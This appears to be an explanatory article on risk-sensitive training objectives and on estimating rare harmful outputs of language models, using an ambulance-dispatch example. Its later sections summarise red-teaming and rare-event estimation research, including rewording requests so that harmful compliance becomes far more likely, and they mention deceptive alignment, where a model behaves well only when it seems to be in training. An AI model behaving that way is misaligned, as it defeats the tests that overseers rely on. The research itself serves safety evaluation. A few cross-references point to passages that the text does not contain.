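Suppose a developer tests two models that predict ambulance arrival times on 100 calls. Model A is off by 1 minute on 95 calls and by 20 minutes on the other 5. Model B is off by 2.2 minutes on every call. The average loss is 1.95 minutes for A and 2.2 for B, so a developer who minimises the average chooses A. On the worst 5 per cent of calls, the average loss is 20 minutes for A and 2.2 for B, so a developer who minimises that average chooses B.

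A judge who thinks B is better has several objectives to choose from. Holland and Tanabe treat each of them, like the mean, as one of many ways to summarize the distribution of losses. The objectives differ mainly in whether a loss gets extra weight for its size or for its rank among the other losses.

### Exponential tilting

*Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) proposes replacing the average loss with

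$$R_\tau = \frac{1}{\tau}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\tau \ell_i}\right),$$

where the developer chooses the number $\tau$, called the tilt. As $\tau$ approaches 0, $R_\tau$ approaches the ordinary average. Positive tilts magnify large losses and negative tilts suppress them. In finance and reinforcement learning, the same quantity is known as the entropic risk.

Model B scores 2.2 at every tilt because all its losses are equal. Model A scores 2.14 at $\tau = 0.02$, 3.50 at $\tau = 0.1$ and 17.0 at $\tau = 1$, so B becomes the better model once the tilt exceeds about 0.025. In training, each example's gradient gets a weight proportional to $e^{\tau\ell_i}$. At $\tau = 0.1$, a 20-minute error has 6.7 times the weight of a 1-minute error, and A's five bad calls together have 26 per cent of the total weight instead of 5 per cent.

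Summing a curved per-example loss can produce every ranking of models that this objective can. For a positive tilt, the logarithm and the constants don't affect the order, so $R_\tau$ ranks models exactly as the sum of $e^{\tau\ell_i}$ does. For a negative tilt, it ranks them as the sum of $-e^{\tau\ell_i}$ does.

This objective treats an extra minute of error as more important the larger the error already is. At $\tau = 0.1$, the weight of an extra minute doubles with about every seven minutes of error. One error of 20 minutes counts as much as 61 errors of 1 minute, compared with 20 under the plain average. Adding the same amount to every loss of both models never changes which model is better, because it multiplies both models' sums by the same factor.

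The tilted loss $R_\tau$ also limits how common severe losses can be. The fraction of calls with a loss of at least $a$ is at most $e^{-\tau(a - R_\tau)}$. For model A and $a = 20$, this bound is 19 per cent at $\tau = 0.1$ and 5 per cent at $\tau = 1$; the true value is 5 per cent. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, 2021) describes tilting as a smooth approximation to the tail probability of the losses.

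When the program trains on one example at a time, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and the tilt disappears. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) therefore drops the logarithm and keeps an exponential loss for each example, but the factor $e^{\tau\ell_i}$ can become very large. At $\tau = 0.2$, it is about 55 for a loss of 20 and nearly 500 million for a loss of 100. In the paper's toy classification task, that tilt required a lower learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

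### Conditional value-at-risk

CVaR at level $\alpha$ averages the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the losses, counting only part of an example if the cut-off falls within it. At $\alpha = 0.05$, CVaR is 20 for model A and 2.2 for model B. B also does better at much higher levels, because A's CVaR is $1 + 0.95/\alpha$ for any $\alpha$ above 0.05, which stays above 2.2 until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.79.

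The definition seems to require sorting the losses. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev found a formula that avoids this:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(L - t,\, 0)\bigr] \right\}.$$

The expression in braces is smallest when a fraction $\alpha$ of the losses lie above $t$. Increasing $t$ slightly raises the first term by the same amount and reduces the excess of each loss above $t$ by that amount, so the slope of the expression is $1 - q(t)/\alpha$, where $q(t)$ is the fraction of losses above $t$. The slope is negative while $q(t)$ is greater than $\alpha$ and positive once it is smaller. At the minimum, the second term is the average amount by which the tail exceeds $t$, so adding $t$ gives the average of the tail.

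For model A at $\alpha = 0.05$, the expression falls from 39 at $t = 0$ to 20 at $t = 1$. It then stays at 20 until $t = 20$, because exactly 5 per cent of the losses lie above any threshold in that range. For model B, it falls from 44 at $t = 0$ to 2.2 at $t = 2.2$. If ties prevent exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of the losses from lying above $t$, as with B, the minimum is where the slope changes sign.

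A developer who wants the model with the lowest CVaR can minimise over the parameters $w$ and the threshold $t$ together:

$$\min_{w,\,t}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left( t + \frac{\max(\ell_i(w) - t,\, 0)}{\alpha} \right).$$

This is an average loss with one extra trained parameter, the threshold $t$. Once $t is given, each term depends on only one example, so examples affect one another only through $t$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, gradient descent lowers $t$ by one small step after an example whose loss is below $t$ and raises it by 19 such steps after one whose loss is above. The steps balance when one example in twenty has a loss above $t$. Examples with losses above $t$ have 20 times their usual effect on the model's parameters, and the rest have none.

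CVaR and this average loss therefore have the same optimum. Yet no sum of per-example losses can reproduce CVaR's ranking, as the inspector's reversal over the worst two of three cases proved. This is possible because CVaR evaluates each model at that model's own best threshold, whereas a fixed per-example loss uses one threshold for all models. If the developer fixed $t$ at 1, model A would score 20 and model B would score 25, which is the wrong order. Any fixed threshold between about 1.3 and 20 ranks these two models correctly.

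If the developer knew the best model's threshold in advance, ordinary training with that threshold would be enough. A model's CVaR is never more than its score at any $t$, so any model with the lowest score at that threshold would also have the lowest possible CVaR. But the right threshold depends on how good the best model is, which the developer usually learns only by training.

CVaR's main weakness is that it ignores errors outside the tail. Suppose model C is off by 2.2 minutes on five calls and exactly right on the other 95. Its CVaR at 5 per cent is 2.2, the same as B's, although it is never worse than B and is better on 95 calls. Similarly, a model that is off by 19.9 minutes on every call has a lower CVaR than model A, though few dispatchers would prefer it.

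A common remedy is to mix CVaR with the average. With equal weights, C scores 1.16, B scores 2.2, A scores 10.98 and the model that is always off by 19.9 minutes scores 19.9. The mixture still needs only one threshold, because the average treats each example separately.

### Rank-weighted averages and the maximum

Mixing CVaR with the average gives one weight to the losses in the tail and a smaller one to the rest. A rank-weighted average lets the weight change at every rank. Let $\ell_{[1]} \ge \ell_{[2]} \ge \dots \ge \ell_{[n]}$ be the losses in decreasing order. The objective is

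$$\sum_{k=1}^n w_k\,\ell_{[k]}, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^n w_k = 1.$$

Equal weights give the ordinary average, and weights of $1/(\alpha n)$ on the first $\alpha n$ ranks give CVaR. Hu and colleagues call such sums "decomposable" because each term contains a single loss. These sums are not additive in general, because an example's weight depends on how many other examples have larger losses.

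Weights that decrease steadily with rank can express a natural judgement, in which the judge draws two calls at random, with replacement, and looks only at the worse one. The expected loss is then a rank-weighted average with $w_k = (2(n-k)+1)/n^2$. For model A, the chance of drawing at least one of the five bad calls is 9.75 per cent, so the expected loss is $0.9025 \times 1 + 0.0975 \times 20 = 2.85$. Model B still scores 2.2. Unlike CVaR, this objective also responds to improvements on the easier calls, though less strongly.

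When the weights never increase from one rank to the next, the objective is a mixture of CVaRs:

$$\sum_{k=1}^n w_k\,\ell_{[k]} = \sum_{k=1}^n k\,(w_k - w_{k+1}) \times (\text{average of the } k \text{ largest losses}),$$

with $w_{n+1} = 0$. Each average on the right can have its own threshold, so the best model again minimises an average loss with extra trained parameters. The number of thresholds is the number of places where the weights drop. CVaR needs one, but the worse-of-two objective needs as many as there are examples, which removes most of the practical advantage. The alternative is to sort, and Hu and colleagues list the cost of sorting large datasets among the main obstacles to using rank-based losses.

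At the other extreme, all the weight goes to the worst case, and the objective is the maximum loss, $\max_i \ell_i$. This is the dispatcher's original judgement. The tilted loss approaches the maximum as $\tau$ grows, and CVaR equals it when $\alpha$ is $1/n$ or less. The maximum is 20 minutes for model A and 2.2 minutes for model B. On $n$ examples, the tilted loss is never above the maximum and never more than $(\log n)/\tau$ below it. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 minutes on 100 calls, the developer would need a tilt of about 46. The term for a 20-minute error would then be $e^{920}$, which is too large for standard 64-bit arithmetic, so programs subtract the largest loss before taking exponentials.

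The maximum has CVaR's indifference in its most extreme form, and adding a single call to the test set can change the whole ranking.

### One formula for several objectives

The threshold in the CVaR formula is a special case of a more general construction. Lee, Park and Shin (2020), in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, study objectives called optimised certainty equivalents, which Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle introduced:

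$$\min_t \bigl\{ t + \mathbb{E}[\phi(L - t)] \bigr\}.$$

Here $\phi$ is a convex function that never decreases, passes through the origin and has a slope of 1 there (or a kink with 1 between its left and right slopes, inclusive). It determines how heavily the objective penalises losses above the anchor $t$ and how much it rewards losses below $t$.

| Function $\phi(x)$ | Resulting objective |
|---|---|
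| $x$ | average loss |
| $(e^{\tau x} - 1)/\tau$ | tilted loss |
| $x + cx^2$ | average plus $c$ times the variance |
| $\max(x, 0)/\alpha$ | CVaR |

The construction shows why tilting is additive and CVaR is not. In tilting, $e^{\tau(L-t)}$ equals $e^{-\tau t}e^{\tau L}$, so the anchor $t$ multiplies every model's sum by the same number. Any fixed anchor therefore gives the same ranking, and the examples do not need a shared one. In CVaR, moving the threshold changes which losses count, as it did for models A and B when $t$ was fixed at 1.

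A separate problem with the variance objective is that it can reward a model for getting worse. The function $x + cx^2$ decreases when $x$ is below $-1/(2c)$, so it meets the conditions only if no loss lies too far below the average. With $c = 2$, model A scores 36.2, while a model that is off by 20 minutes on every call scores only 20 because its losses don't vary, even though A is never worse than that model and is far better on 95 calls.

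### When the worst losses come from bad data

All these objectives treat a severe loss as evidence of a severe failure, but it may be evidence of a wrong label. Suppose someone recorded one ambulance's arrival time incorrectly. Model B predicts the true time and gets a loss of 50 on that call, while model A has learned to reproduce the wrong record and has the same losses as before.

| Objective | A | B | B with one wrong record |
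|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.95 | 2.2 | 2.68 |
| Tilted, $\tau = 0.1$ | 3.50 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| Worse of two random calls | 2.85 | 2.2 | 3.15 |
| CVaR, worst 5 per cent | 20 | 2.2 | 11.76 |
| Maximum | 20 | 2.2 | 50 |

The wrong record raises B's average by 0.48 and its CVaR by 9.56, 20 times as much. It also moves A ahead of B under the tilted loss, the worse-of-two objective and the maximum. CVaR still puts B first here only because it averages the wrong record with four good ones.

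Methods for mislabelled data often give large losses less weight instead. Lee and colleagues formalise these methods with inverted optimised certainty equivalents, such as inverted CVaR, which is the average over the *lowest* losses. They show that inverted CVaR describes an existing method in which two models train side by side, each choosing the examples with the smallest losses for the other to learn from. They also measure how fast each objective changes as a tiny share of contaminated data enters. For the ordinary average, this rate grows without limit as the contaminating loss grows. With a tilt of $-0.1$, a contaminated share of 1 per cent can raise the objective by only about 0.1, however large the bad losses are.

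But an inverted objective drops the losses from real catastrophes along with those from wrong labels. The average over the lowest 95 losses is 1 for model A and 2.2 for model B, so A ranks first even if every record is correct. Hu and colleagues' survey describes a compromise called the average of ranked range, which drops the few largest losses and averages the next ones. If the developer drops the worst call and averages the next four, B scores 2.2 with or without the wrong record, and A scores 20. This works as long as the developer knows roughly how many records are bad. If the dropped call is a genuine disaster, the objective misses it. The developer can't tell a disaster from a bad record by the losses alone, so somebody has to inspect the records.

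### Fine-tuning language models on their worst responses

Language models are a practical test of CVaR because a model that is harmless on average may still occasionally produce a toxic response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores each response, and training increases the average score minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The usual safety constraint limits average harmfulness. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues object in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) that very good responses can then offset toxic ones.

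Risk-Averse RLHF gradually restricts training to the responses with the lowest scores. In each round, the model writes a batch of responses and a fixed reward model scores them. Updates use the whole batch at first, then a shrinking share of it, until they use only the worst fraction $\alpha$. The narrowing is gradual because a model trained only on failures early on may never learn what a success looks like. For the same reason, training starts from a model already fine-tuned on positive examples.

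Chaudhary and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). In one task, the models had to complete IMDB film reviews in a positive tone. In two others, they had to continue potentially toxic text harmlessly. The paper reports results for the most negative or toxic prompts out of 5,000. On the most negative film reviews, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −2.61 before fine-tuning, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the standard deviations over three training runs were 0.37 for ordinary RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version. GPT-J scored −1.51 with ordinary RLHF and −1.11 with the risk-averse version, in a single run.

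These scores are averages over difficult prompts, not over the worst responses. A model could improve its average on difficult prompts and still give a terrible answer to one in a hundred of them. The results show that concentrating on low scores helps on hard tasks, but they are weaker evidence about rare failures.

The protection made the model's text somewhat less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a reference text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 on positive reviews. When the program narrowed training from the worst 40 per cent of responses to the worst 20 per cent, average reward rose from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity rose from 46.3 to 48.6. Risk-averse training can achieve a higher average reward than training on the average, because the training objective also includes the penalty for drift, which these reward figures leave out, and because a training run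 may not find the best model for its objective.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, measured the tail of the responses directly. They also made $\alpha$ an input to the model, so that a user could adjust a single model's caution without retraining it. Their method uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with the signs reversed, because the bad outcomes are low rewards. A small neural network predicts the threshold from the prompt and $\alpha$, and is trained together with the language model.

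The value judgement depends on whether severe losses are identified across prompts or within each prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues' program sorts responses across a batch of different prompts, so a prompt that always produces bad responses gets extra weight. Liu and colleagues compute CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. Responses to the same prompt jointly determine its threshold, but the objective is additive across prompts, so a prompt on which every response is equally terrible gets no more weight than any other.

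They trained the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M at $\alpha$ values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tested it at the values in between. For each test prompt, they drew 64 responses and averaged the scores of the lowest-scoring fraction. They also trained comparison models with Risk-Averse RLHF, each at one fixed level, and these show the drawbacks of tail protection most clearly. In the table, Safe-RLHF tests for harmful responses and RealToxicityPrompts tests for toxic continuations. Higher scores are better throughout.

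| Task | Level used in training | Average over worst 20% of responses | Average over worst 80% of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Safe-RLHF | worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| IMDB | worst 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| IMDB | worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | worst 10% | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | worst 90% | −0.292 | −0.094 |

Training on the worst 10 per cent greatly improved the lower tail in all three tasks. It did not reduce the broader average on the two safety tasks, but on IMDB film reviews it lowered the average over the worst 80 per cent from 0.89 to 0.79. The IMDB score is a probability, so the best fifth of each model's responses must score between that model's worst-80-per-cent average and 1. Average reward over all responses therefore fell by between about 0.06 and 0.12. This drop could be noise, because the standard deviation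 across five training runs was about 0.25 for each model.

The pattern was similar for larger models. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on the worst 10 per cent instead of the worst 90 per cent raised the Safe-RLHF score from 5.68 to 8.59 over the worst fifth of responses and from 8.86 to 9.25 over the worst 80 per cent. With Pythia-2.8B, the same change again lowered the average over the worst 80 per cent only on film reviews, from 0.90 to 0.80.

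The single adjustable model came close to matching separate models trained for each level. On Safe-RLHF, the adjustable Pythia-70M scored 8.54 over the worst fifth of responses, against 8.58 for a model trained specifically for that level. Moving $\alpha$ from 0.16 to 0.46 lowered the average over the worst fifth from 8.55 to 6.12. The separate models that Liu and colleagues trained with the learned threshold beat Risk-Averse RLHF's sorting method in most cases. This supports treating the threshold as a trained parameter in practice, although their theorem guarantees only convergence to a point where small changes no longer help, which may not be the best model.

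These scores come from reward models, which are imperfect substitutes for human judgement, so Liu and colleagues also had another language model, Gemma 4, compare the safety of the responses. On Safe-RLHF, it rated the specialised models' responses safer than the adjustable model's in 52 to 56 per cent of comparisons, which is consistent with the small gap in reward.

A developer still has to choose $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues say that no accepted procedure exists for this and that users of CVaR usually follow a regulation or try several values. Researchers in energy applications often use levels between 0.1 and 0.01. With 64 responses per prompt, a level of 0.01 would depend on a single response.

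## Events too rare to appear in the training sample

A developer who averages over the worst 1 per cent of responses can collect some of them. Other failures are so rare that a test set of ordinary size contains none, so the average, CVaR and the maximum all leave them out.

Suppose a dispatch service tests two models that direct ambulances, each on 100,000 calls. Model D has an average loss of 2 minutes on ordinary calls, but about once in a million calls it sends the ambulance to the wrong city, which the service considers as bad as a million minutes of delay. Model E has an average loss of 2.5 minutes and never makes this mistake. E is the better model, because the fault adds $10^{-6} \times 10^6 = 1$ minute to D's expected loss, raising it to 3 minutes.

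Expected loss ranks the two models as the service does, but the test usually doesn't. The chance that the fault never occurs in 100,000 calls is $(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}$, or about 0.905. If it never occurs, D's measured average is 2, and D looks better than E. If it occurs at least once, D's measured average is 12 or more. The fault's measured contribution is correct on average over many test sets, but in any single test set it is a multiple of 10, while the correct value is 1.

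Raising the penalty for the fault doesn't help in training either, because any finite penalty multiplied by zero occurrences is zero. An infinite penalty would make the ranking useless. Language models usually give every word some positive probability, so all such models could write the catastrophic text and would tie with an infinite expected loss.

CVaR and the maximum have the same gap, since a developer computes them from the same sample. For a model whose other losses are all 0, the fault contributes the following amounts:

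| Objective | True value | Sample without the fault (90.5% of samples) | Sample with one occurrence (9.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst 5 per cent | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Maximum | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

### What a clean test rules out

A test without failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about $-\ln(0.05)/n$, or roughly $3/n$. So after $n$ trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below $3/n$, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

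After 100,000 clean calls, the dispatch service can therefore rule out a fault more common than about one in 33,000. If each occurrence carries a loss of a million minutes, a fault at that rate would add 30 minutes to the expected loss per call, so the test leaves open any contribution between 0 and 30. Lowering the bound to 1 minute would take 3 million clean calls. Measuring the fault's probability to within about 10 per cent would take around 100 occurrences, which means 100 million calls if the fault occurs once in a million.

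Very unlikely events happen regularly in large deployments. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026. At that scale, a failure with a probability of one in 100 million per user per week would happen about 12 times a week. A week-long trial with 100,000 users would miss it 99.9 per cent of the time.

### When good average performance is enough

The gap matters more when one decision can do more damage. If the loss on any call is at most 60 minutes, a failure too rare to appear in 100,000 calls adds at most about $60 \times 3/100{,}000 = 0.0018$ minutes to the expected loss, with the same 95 per cent confidence, which is small enough for the service to ignore.

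*Low Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) uses a similar condition to divide the problem of AI alignment, which is getting AI systems to act as people intend. A setting is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain the system. In a high-stakes setting, a single failure may be irrecoverable even if the system is retrained afterwards. Christiano calls this part of the problem "handling catastrophes".

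He argues that in a low-stakes setting the main difficulty is finding a good objective. When the inputs change, the system may perform badly for a while, but developers can retrain it on the new cases before much harm builds up, so they don't have to anticipate every difficult case.

To make this precise, let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. Let $y_t$ be the actual output and $y_t^*$ the aligned one. Since $U_t(y_t)$ already assumes aligned behaviour from step $t+1$ onwards, it equals $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$. The total shortfall from using the actual system is then

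$$U_0(y_0^*) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \bigl(U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\bigr),$$

because the intermediate terms cancel. The shortfall is a sum over decisions, although each term includes the consequences of that decision for the whole future.

A system that keeps learning from its decisions can keep such a sum small. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can change the utility, and $k$ the number of steps before training catches up with new data. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), stochastic gradient descent keeps the total shortfall over $T$ decisions, relative to a fixed aligned model, within a constant times $\rho k\sqrt{T}$. The average shortfall per decision is therefore at most a constant times $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks as $T$ grows.

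Ignoring the constant, suppose $\rho = 1$ and $k = 100$. After a million decisions the bound is 0.1 per decision, and after 100 million it is 0.01. The number of decisions needed to reach a given bound grows with the square of the largest possible loss, so if one decision can instead lead to a loss of a million, it takes $10^{18}$ decisions to bring the bound down to 0.1.

Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the proof does not apply to them. Christiano replies that failures of optimisation hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, and that the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He considers this heuristic argument plausible and the experiments he knows of consistent with it. But the argument does not compare that model with the people or software it would replace, which may do better. That comparison matters to anyone deciding whether to use the system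 at all.

The argument also assumes that developers can compute $U_t$. Christiano concedes that they can't, since the right decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. He settles for the weaker goal of doing as well as the aligned model in subjective expectation. Developers then depend heavily on the training signal, which has to be right about every new kind of case the system meets.

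A situation can be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. Things could still deteriorate if people didn't understand what each step was doing. Retraining would not correct this, because the harm would not show up in the losses.

Many current uses of AI also mix the two settings. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that one rare sequence of actions by an AI agent could delete a production database or make an irreversible financial transaction. The same agent may spend most of its time on edits that anyone can undo. Developers can sometimes lower the stakes, for instance by keeping backups that the agent cannot reach. Where they can't, they need to estimate how often the failure will happen.

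### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only whether a model failed discards information about how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model has refused in every test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

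Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small set of prompts to predict the highest in a much larger one. They convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, allows three shapes for the upper tail of such scores. They assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls along a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

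Under this assumption, if $p$ is the highest elicitation probability among the prompts, $-\log p$ shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If $p$ is about $10^{-6}$ for 100 prompts and $10^{-4}$ for 1,000, then $-\log p$ shrinks by a third at each step. The forecast for $p$ is then about 0.002 for 10,000 prompts and 0.017 for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the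 time, compared with 72 per cent for the log-normal method.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They used substances whose highest elicitation probability among 100 prompts was below 0.5, and the forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether it would exceed 0.5 in the larger set.

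The researchers report that their simulated deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than their test sets. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts with "slightly more extrapolation", but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would span six orders of magnitude, twice the range they tested. Nobody has checked whether the straight line holds that far. The method also assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, but attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail.

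The forecast would not predict a failure that has no near misses. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, discuss deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well only when its input suggests that it is in training. Ordinary test prompts might then all have elicitation probabilities near zero, leaving no trend to extrapolate. They propose estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour over a distribution broad enough to include any input the model could receive in use.

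### Searching for failures

Developers also search for failures deliberately, which is called red-teaming. This changes the distribution of test cases, so the average loss no longer estimates the expected loss in use. Suppose a search provokes model D's fault in one test out of ten. The fault adds 100,000 to the average loss over the search, compared with 1 in ordinary use. The larger number measures how good the search is at finding the fault.

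Importance sampling corrects for the change by weighting each case. If $P(x)$ is the probability of case $x$ in ordinary use and $Q(x)$ its probability in the search, then

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is a failure}]\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the search makes every failing case 100,000 times more likely, each failure found counts as $10^{-5}$ of a failure. The weighted average is $0.1 \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-6}$, which is the correct probability. The formula requires that the search can reach every failure that can happen in use.

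A developer who trains on the search cases without the weights still minimises an average loss, but one in which the fault counts as 100,000 times worse than the service judged it to be. This may be a sensible way to make a model learn from a rare failure, as long as the developer doesn't report the result as the expected loss in use.

Wu and Hilton compared ways of estimating small probabilities in language models with one, two and four layers. They drew prompts from eight artificial distributions and estimated how often a particular word or word fragment would be the model's top prediction. To get reference values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts and selected targets with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would produce, on average, less than one occurrence of even the most common target.

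Importance sampling gave the best estimates. The second-best method did not need to find a prompt that caused the failure. It split the model's internal activity into two components, treated them as independent and recombined them across prompts, so that $n$ observations gave $n^2$ artificial ones. Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because the probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when a search for an input that produces it fails. For example, it is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output of a cryptographic hash function, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate if the function's outputs are treated as random.

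Which estimator is best also depends on a value judgement about errors. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$, for a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$. This loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Under squared error, estimating zero for a one-in-a-million event would give a loss of only $10^{-12}$.

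Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that changing the relative penalties for overestimates and underestimates reversed the ranking of the leading methods on the same benchmark. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, six steps with a probability of one in ten give a probability of $10^{-6}$. When the penalties were roughly equal, their method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the recombination method won because it tended to overestimate. The reference values are also uncertain. At $10^{-9}$, they rest on about four occurrences, which gives a standard error of nearly half the value.

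These experiments varied the prompt and always took the model's top prediction. In ordinary use, a chatbot samples its responses, so the same prompt can produce many safe responses and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 responses to each. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests. When its responses were sampled, it complied at least once in 10,000 responses with 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent.

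Another model judged which responses were harmful, and rare mistakes by that judge could inflate these figures. Even if every response were safe, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would flag at least one response to about 63 per cent of requests. The lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made such mistakes less often than that, at least for Olmo's responses.

Angell and colleagues avoided sampling 10,000 responses each time by shifting each model's internal activity to make harmful responses more likely, then weighting the responses by importance sampling. Their estimates matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 were enough for probabilities around $10^{-4}$. They also had another model reword the requests 25 times without trying to provoke harm. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated probability of a harmful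 response from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 0.19. Plain sampling with 10,000 responses can't confirm the lower value, but the change is large enough to show that an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others.

Yang and colleagues estimated much smaller probabilities by changing the model's weights to make a chosen event more common. They tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters. For events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$ in their most verifiable setting, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, including training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95 per cent of estimates for events below $10^{-7}$ were within a factor of about 16 of the reference. The comparison method, from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026),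 explores responses through a chain of small changes. It found no occurrences of events rarer than about $10^{-5}$.

The main danger is a search that finds only some of the ways to fail. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, each with probability $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The search produces the first in a tenth of its samples and the second in one in 100,000. With 1,000 samples, it misses the second kind 99 per cent of the time, and the estimate is about half the true value. In the other 1 per cent, a single occurrence with a weight of 0.05 makes the estimate about 50 times too high. The estimate is still correct on average, but it depends on a failure that is too rare to appear in most sets of search samples.

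Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift computation towards unfinished responses that seem more likely to end in the failure. They don't have to train a separate model for the search, but their method still depends on recognising early signs of the failure. With all of these methods, someone must also specify the failure in advance.

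If the dispatch service can estimate the fault's probability, it can add the missing term to D's average loss. E is better if the fault occurs in more than one in 2 million calls, because the fault then adds more to D's average loss than the 0.5 minutes by which D is better on ordinary calls. The true rate is one in a million, so E is better, but the service would still choose D if its estimate were ten times too low.

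## When a reweighted average leads to the same model

Tilted losses, CVaR and the charge for pairs of errors all depart from the plain average, but a training step on any of them still adds up the gradients of separate losses. Let the objective be a smooth function $F$ of the loss profile, $J(w) = F(\ell_1(w),\dots,\ell_n(w))$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla J(w) = \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i\,\nabla \ell_i(w), \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \ell_i}.$$

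The weight $\lambda_i$ is the rate at which the objective rises with the loss on example $i$, given the current losses on all the examples. If the program held these weights fixed and minimised the weighted sum of the losses instead, its next step would be the same. Training on a non-additive objective is therefore training on an average loss whose weights the program recomputes at every step.

The total $T$, which includes a penalty for each pair of errors among three examples, gives the first example a weight of $1 + L_2 + L_3$. If the current losses are 1, 2 and 5, the three weights are 8, 7 and 4. The example with the largest loss gets the smallest weight because lowering a small loss also lowers its product with the large one. If training then lowers the third loss to 0 and the other two stay the same, the weights become 3, 2 and 4.

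An objective can be additive even if its weights change. In a sum of curved losses, the weight on each example depends only on that example's loss, so the ratio of two weights cannot depend on a third loss. Under $T$, the ratio of the weights on losses of 1 and 2 is 3/2 when the third loss is 0 and 8/7 when it is 5, which is another way to see that $T$ is not separable.

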